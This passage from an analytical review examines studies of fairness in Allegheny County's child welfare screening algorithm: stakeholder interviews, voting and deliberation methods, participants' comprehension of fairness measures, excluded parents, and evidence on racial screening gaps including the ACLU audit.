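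Cheng and colleagues suggest voting as one solution and point to a system for distributing donated food in Pittsburgh. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations each answer 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should receive a donation. The researchers used the answers to train a model of each person's views. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared the two, 10 chose the trained model and five chose their own rules. For each new donation, every person's model ranks all possible recipients.

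The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, which awards points for each position, as in the table. The option with the most points comes first. The Borda count can't produce a cycle, because it gives every option a total, but it can produce a tie. In the example, A, B and C each receive 3 points, so the developer would need another way to choose.

Using this approach for child welfare would require much more from participants than the 2021 interviews did. The Borda count needs complete rankings, and 14 answers are probably too few to model how someone would rank new cases. A ranking also doesn't determine how many reports should be classed as high-risk. Someone would still have to decide how much each group's votes count. In the food project, participants on average gave the nonprofit's staff 46 percent of the voting power, recipient organizations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent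 and donors 11 percent. Call screeners and the families they screen might find it harder to agree on such a division.

The other solution Cheng and colleagues mention is deliberation, in which stakeholders discuss their disagreements. It could use the reasons that a vote leaves out. S6, for instance, thought that a 12-year-old could explain what was happening more easily than a 4-year-old, and someone who saw no reason to consider age might find that persuasive. If people still disagreed afterward, the developer would need a voting rule anyway.

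## What the answers mean and whose views they are

Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method lets stakeholders "comprehensively convey their fairness viewpoints." That is true only if the participants answered the same questions, understood the rules they were judging, and included the people the algorithm affects. But the researchers report that participants interpreted the questions differently and that important groups were missing.

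### Three readings of one question

The interviewers asked whether a fair algorithm should satisfy a given rule. The researchers found from participants' reasons that people had been answering at least three different questions. Some considered whether following the rule is enough to make an algorithm fair, others whether an algorithm that breaks the rule must be unfair, and others whether designers should force the algorithm to comply.

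One participant wanted similar rates of high-risk labels across groups but thought a difference could also be acceptable. The researchers class this as treating equal rates as sufficient for fairness. P1 held almost the same view, that an algorithm should ideally label groups at similar rates but "does not have to" in order to be fair. But he took the question to be about whether equal rates were necessary, so he answered no for all five attributes. Two people who roughly agreed could therefore be counted on opposite sides. P1 called the question "weird" because a no seemed to mean that a fair algorithm shouldn't label groups at the same rate.

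P2 and S8 also answered no to every question about statistical parity, but they were objecting to its enforcement when they complained about manipulation and trying to hit a target number. Neither said that equal rates would be unfair if they came about on their own, and the researchers acknowledge that both might have called such rates fair.

These three people gave 15 of the 34 "no" answers on parity, and P1 and S8 gave 10 of the 20 on equalized odds. If those answers had all been "yes", support for parity would have risen from 43 to 68 percent and support for equalized odds from 67 to 83 percent. Equalized odds would still have more support, but a designer would draw very different conclusions about parity.

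The question about unawareness has a similar weakness. The interviewers asked whether a fair algorithm should be aware of an attribute, and the researchers counted a "no" as support for leaving the attribute out. Someone who thought the algorithm didn't need the attribute would have given the same answer as someone who wanted to forbid its use.

In the method's favor, asking for reasons revealed the confusion, which a yes-or-no questionnaire would have hidden. The researchers recommend that future questions specify whether a rule is necessary, sufficient or mandatory. An interviewer could do this without technical terms by asking whether unequal rates could ever be fair, whether equal rates would be enough, and whether designers should enforce equality even if that made predictions less accurate.

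### Did participants understand the rules?

The researchers didn't test comprehension. They also didn't compare their method with another, such as the same interview without the display, so we don't know how much the display helped.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, point out that the designers of earlier tools for non-experts, including the 2021 one, assumed that people understood the fairness measures. They tested this assumption with FairAware, a dashboard for checking a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. It shows four fairness measures, including statistical parity but not equalized odds, and combines them into an overall score using weights the user can change. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers took part online. After an introductory tour, they took a nine-question test, spent about 17 minutes on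 tasks with the dashboard, and took the test again.

In one task, participants chose an attribute, such as gender, and named the group within it that the system disadvantaged most. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute instead of the group. But the median test score rose only from 39.6 to 43.2 percent. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to find the right group, while people with higher test scores were not. The dashboard shows which group scores worst, so a user can identify it without knowing what the measures mean.

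People's confidence in their own understanding was only weakly correlated with their test scores (0.26, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). It was more strongly correlated with how familiar they had already felt with fairness measures (0.51).

The finding about confidence probably applies to the 2021 interviews too. A participant can give a fluent reason for supporting equalized odds while thinking of overall accuracy, and nothing in the interview was designed to detect this. The low test scores are weaker evidence about the interviews, because FairAware's users worked alone and 72 percent of the points on the test concerned the combined score, which the 2021 display did not have. Only 16 percent came from questions directly about what the measures meant. The 2021 participants had three rules to consider and a researcher on the call throughout. Interviewers can correct misunderstandings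 they notice, but they may also nudge someone toward an answer.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension checks and suggest giving more weight to the views of people who understand the measures. The checks would be easy to add to an interview like the 2021 one. A researcher could show a participant two groups of labeled cases and ask which rule the algorithm had broken. Weighting people's views is riskier, because a parent who has been through an investigation might do badly on a question about false positive rates and still know more than the researchers about how a false positive harms a family.

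### The people who were missing

The researchers excluded parents with experience of the county's child welfare system. They also excluded children, because the questions were sensitive and children would have understood little about the system. There were good ethical reasons for excluding both groups, but it meant the researchers heard little from the people with the most direct experience of what follows a high-risk label. The researchers also say that future studies should include more supervisors, administrators and executives.

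Any parent could be considered a stakeholder, since anyone can call the hotline about any family. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite an estimate that child protection agencies come into contact with about a third of American children before they turn 18. But they also report that Black children are 88 percent more likely than White children to be the subject of an investigation, and the 2021 paper lists none of the four parents in the study as Black.

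The missing experience matters because some participants saw the high-risk label as a way to get help to children. This idea was behind S4's call to give people of color priority and S6's preference for higher accuracy in larger groups. On this view, a false negative deprives a child of help and a false positive does little damage. But if an investigation is itself harmful, a false positive hurts a family, and a group that receives more high-risk labels bears more of that harm. Two people could both demand equal rates of high-risk labels, one to distribute help and the other to limit intrusion.

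Some parents have described investigations as harmful. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022), one mother said that workers had stripped her child naked, searched her cabinets and turned her house upside down. Another said that she had called a domestic violence hotline for help and that the agency had investigated her and taken her child. These are individual accounts, and an investigation can also bring a family services it needs. Rittenhouse and colleagues say they don't know the harms and benefits of an investigation or how these differ by race. But a study of what counts as fair should include people who have experienced those harms.

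### Whether to use such tools at all

Four of the 2021 researchers, including Zhu, also worked on the 2022 study, which asked a broader question. The 2021 interviewers invited participants to say if they were uncomfortable with using an algorithm. The researchers treated such comments as feedback for retraining the model, though retraining can't satisfy someone who thinks the agency shouldn't have the model at all.

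Stapleton and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people. Most were parents whom an agency had investigated or people who worked in child welfare, and many were both. The researchers, who worked independently of any agency, explained how predictive models work, asked what an ideal system for protecting children would look like, and had participants propose changes. Two of the workshops were for affected parents only, so they could speak without agency staff present.

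Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about whether current models would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, eight were neutral and five agreed. Many thought the models would extend surveillance of poor, Black and Latino families and give workers more power over them. A few thought the models could reduce individual workers' biases while larger reforms were under way.

Many participants wanted to use the data to examine the agencies instead of the families. One child welfare worker argued that six past cases show that the agency failed to help six times, which reveals more about the agency than about the parents. Others proposed a tool that would advise teachers and other people who must report suspected abuse when *not* to call the hotline and where else a family could get help. Some would use predictions to offer housing or childcare, though others feared that families who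 accepted help would face more scrutiny. Participants also suggested giving money directly to families, reducing caseloads, improving staff training and changing the reporting laws. Some wanted to abolish the child welfare system, but several parents who were highly critical of it preferred to shrink and reform it.

An agency administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need." Many participants replied that the wording mattered less than who applied the label and what they did with it. This is a problem for any study that asks people to judge labels separately from their consequences.

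These participants don't represent all affected families either. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and an organization for affected parents, so they probably attracted critics of the system. Most participants lived in New York or California, and only a few had been in foster care or adopted. Views were more mixed in earlier workshops led by Anna Brown, where, according to Cheng and colleagues, families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms but worried about bias. But Brown's team was working with an agency on a planned model and did not ask whether the agency should use one at all.

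### Judging the screener and the algorithm together

The 2021 interviews mostly concerned the algorithm's predictions, but people make the final decision in Allegheny County. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that what matters is the fairness of the whole process, including how screeners use the score. Some of the same researchers then studied those decisions.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the county's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with those the first version of the AFST would have produced alone. They assumed the algorithm would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more.

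| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the AFST | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the AFST | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The AFST alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The researchers also tried other cutoffs, and the workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every one from 10 upward.

To find out why, they watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. Most of these workers looked at the details of the current report and often disregarded scores they thought reflected a family's long history with public services. In one case, the AFST gave a family the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. Because Black families tend to have more contact with public services, such corrections could narrow the gap even though most workers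 were not deliberately trying to balance the numbers. Some workers also considered race directly, because they believed people report Black families for conduct they would overlook in White families.

The algorithm alone would have been more accurate, at 51.0 percent compared with 46.5 percent for workers using it. But the researchers measured accuracy by later removals and repeat reports, which the algorithm was trained to predict. The workers were mainly judging whether a child was in immediate danger, so the researchers say the comparison may test them on something they were not trying to do.

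Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with an algorithm acting alone is "purely theoretical," because the county never intended the AFST to work without people. The 2022 researchers also call it hypothetical. The comparison can still show how decisions would change if workers followed the scores more closely, but not whether introducing the tool made decisions fairer. The actual gap fell from 11.3 to 9 points, but the 2022 researchers did not attribute the drop to the tool, because other policies changed around the same time.

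### Did the tool narrow the gap?

Rittenhouse and colleagues addressed that question with almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. They attribute a 3.3-point fall in the Black-White screening gap, which had been 11 points, to the AFST. The gap fell most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, by 6 points, or 65 percent. Across all reports, the gap partly returned in later years, but the improvement among the highest-risk reports lasted.

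They also examined whether a child was removed from home within three months. They used abuse reports as a comparison group because the county has to investigate these whatever the score. This helps separate the tool's effect from other changes that affected Black and White families differently. The Black-White gap in removals fell by 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent. This estimate is fairly uncertain and meets only a lenient standard of statistical significance, although a simpler before-and-after comparison gave a similar and more precise result.

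Both kinds of error became less common for both groups:

| Share of reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a child was removed within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Screened in, but no child was removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |

These figures appear to be shares of all reports, so they are not the error rates used in equalized odds. The improvement was also uneven, since among the highest-risk reports the county missed fewer children who were later removed but investigated more families where no removal followed. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that children of both races were probably better off, partly because an investigation may help a family even if no removal follows. Many parents in the 2022 workshops would dispute that assumption.

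The two studies point to different conclusions about how much freedom screeners should have. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the high-risk protocol, which makes an investigation the default and so leaves less room for human bias. The 2022 researchers credit workers' willingness to disagree with the score and advise caution about even this partial automation. Both could be right, because a default can make screeners treat Black and White families with the same score more alike, while workers' discretion can compensate for scores that are too high for some families.

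Both teams had ties to the county. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the AFST under contract, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics company. The 2022 researchers depended on the county for data and access to staff but say they did the analysis independently. Chouldechova, who co-wrote the 2021 study, had also written a 2018 paper on the tool with Vaithianathan. These ties make outside scrutiny more valuable, though they don't invalidate the results.

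The American Civil Liberties Union's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, draws on county data and the inner workings of a version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in use in 2021. The auditors argue that decisions which look technical are policy choices that the public had little say in. They object to the use of criminal justice and behavioral health records, which reflect past discrimination, and of facts that a family can never change. They also criticize judging a household by its highest-scoring child. In their example, a report concerns a 5-year-old with a score of 5, but a 15-year-old sibling's score of 18 places the whole family under the high-risk protocol. Under this method, 33 percent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households.

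That difference does not by itself prove bias, because the groups may differ in true risk. It also doesn't contradict the finding that screening gaps narrowed, since the auditors looked at how the tool classifies families and Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at how decisions changed. The auditors object more fundamentally to using removals as the measure of true risk. The tool influences which families the county investigates, and an investigation can lead to a removal, which then seems to confirm the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the AFST is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken. Investigators don't see the score, which supports this reply, but the county is still less likely to remove a child from a family it never investigates.

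The ACLU auditors don't try to settle whether the tool is fair, and the county had not commented on their findings when they published them. Their criticisms raise questions that the 2021 interviews left out. Each card described one child, so participants never considered whether one sibling's score should lead to an investigation of the whole household, or how high a score should be before an investigation becomes the default.
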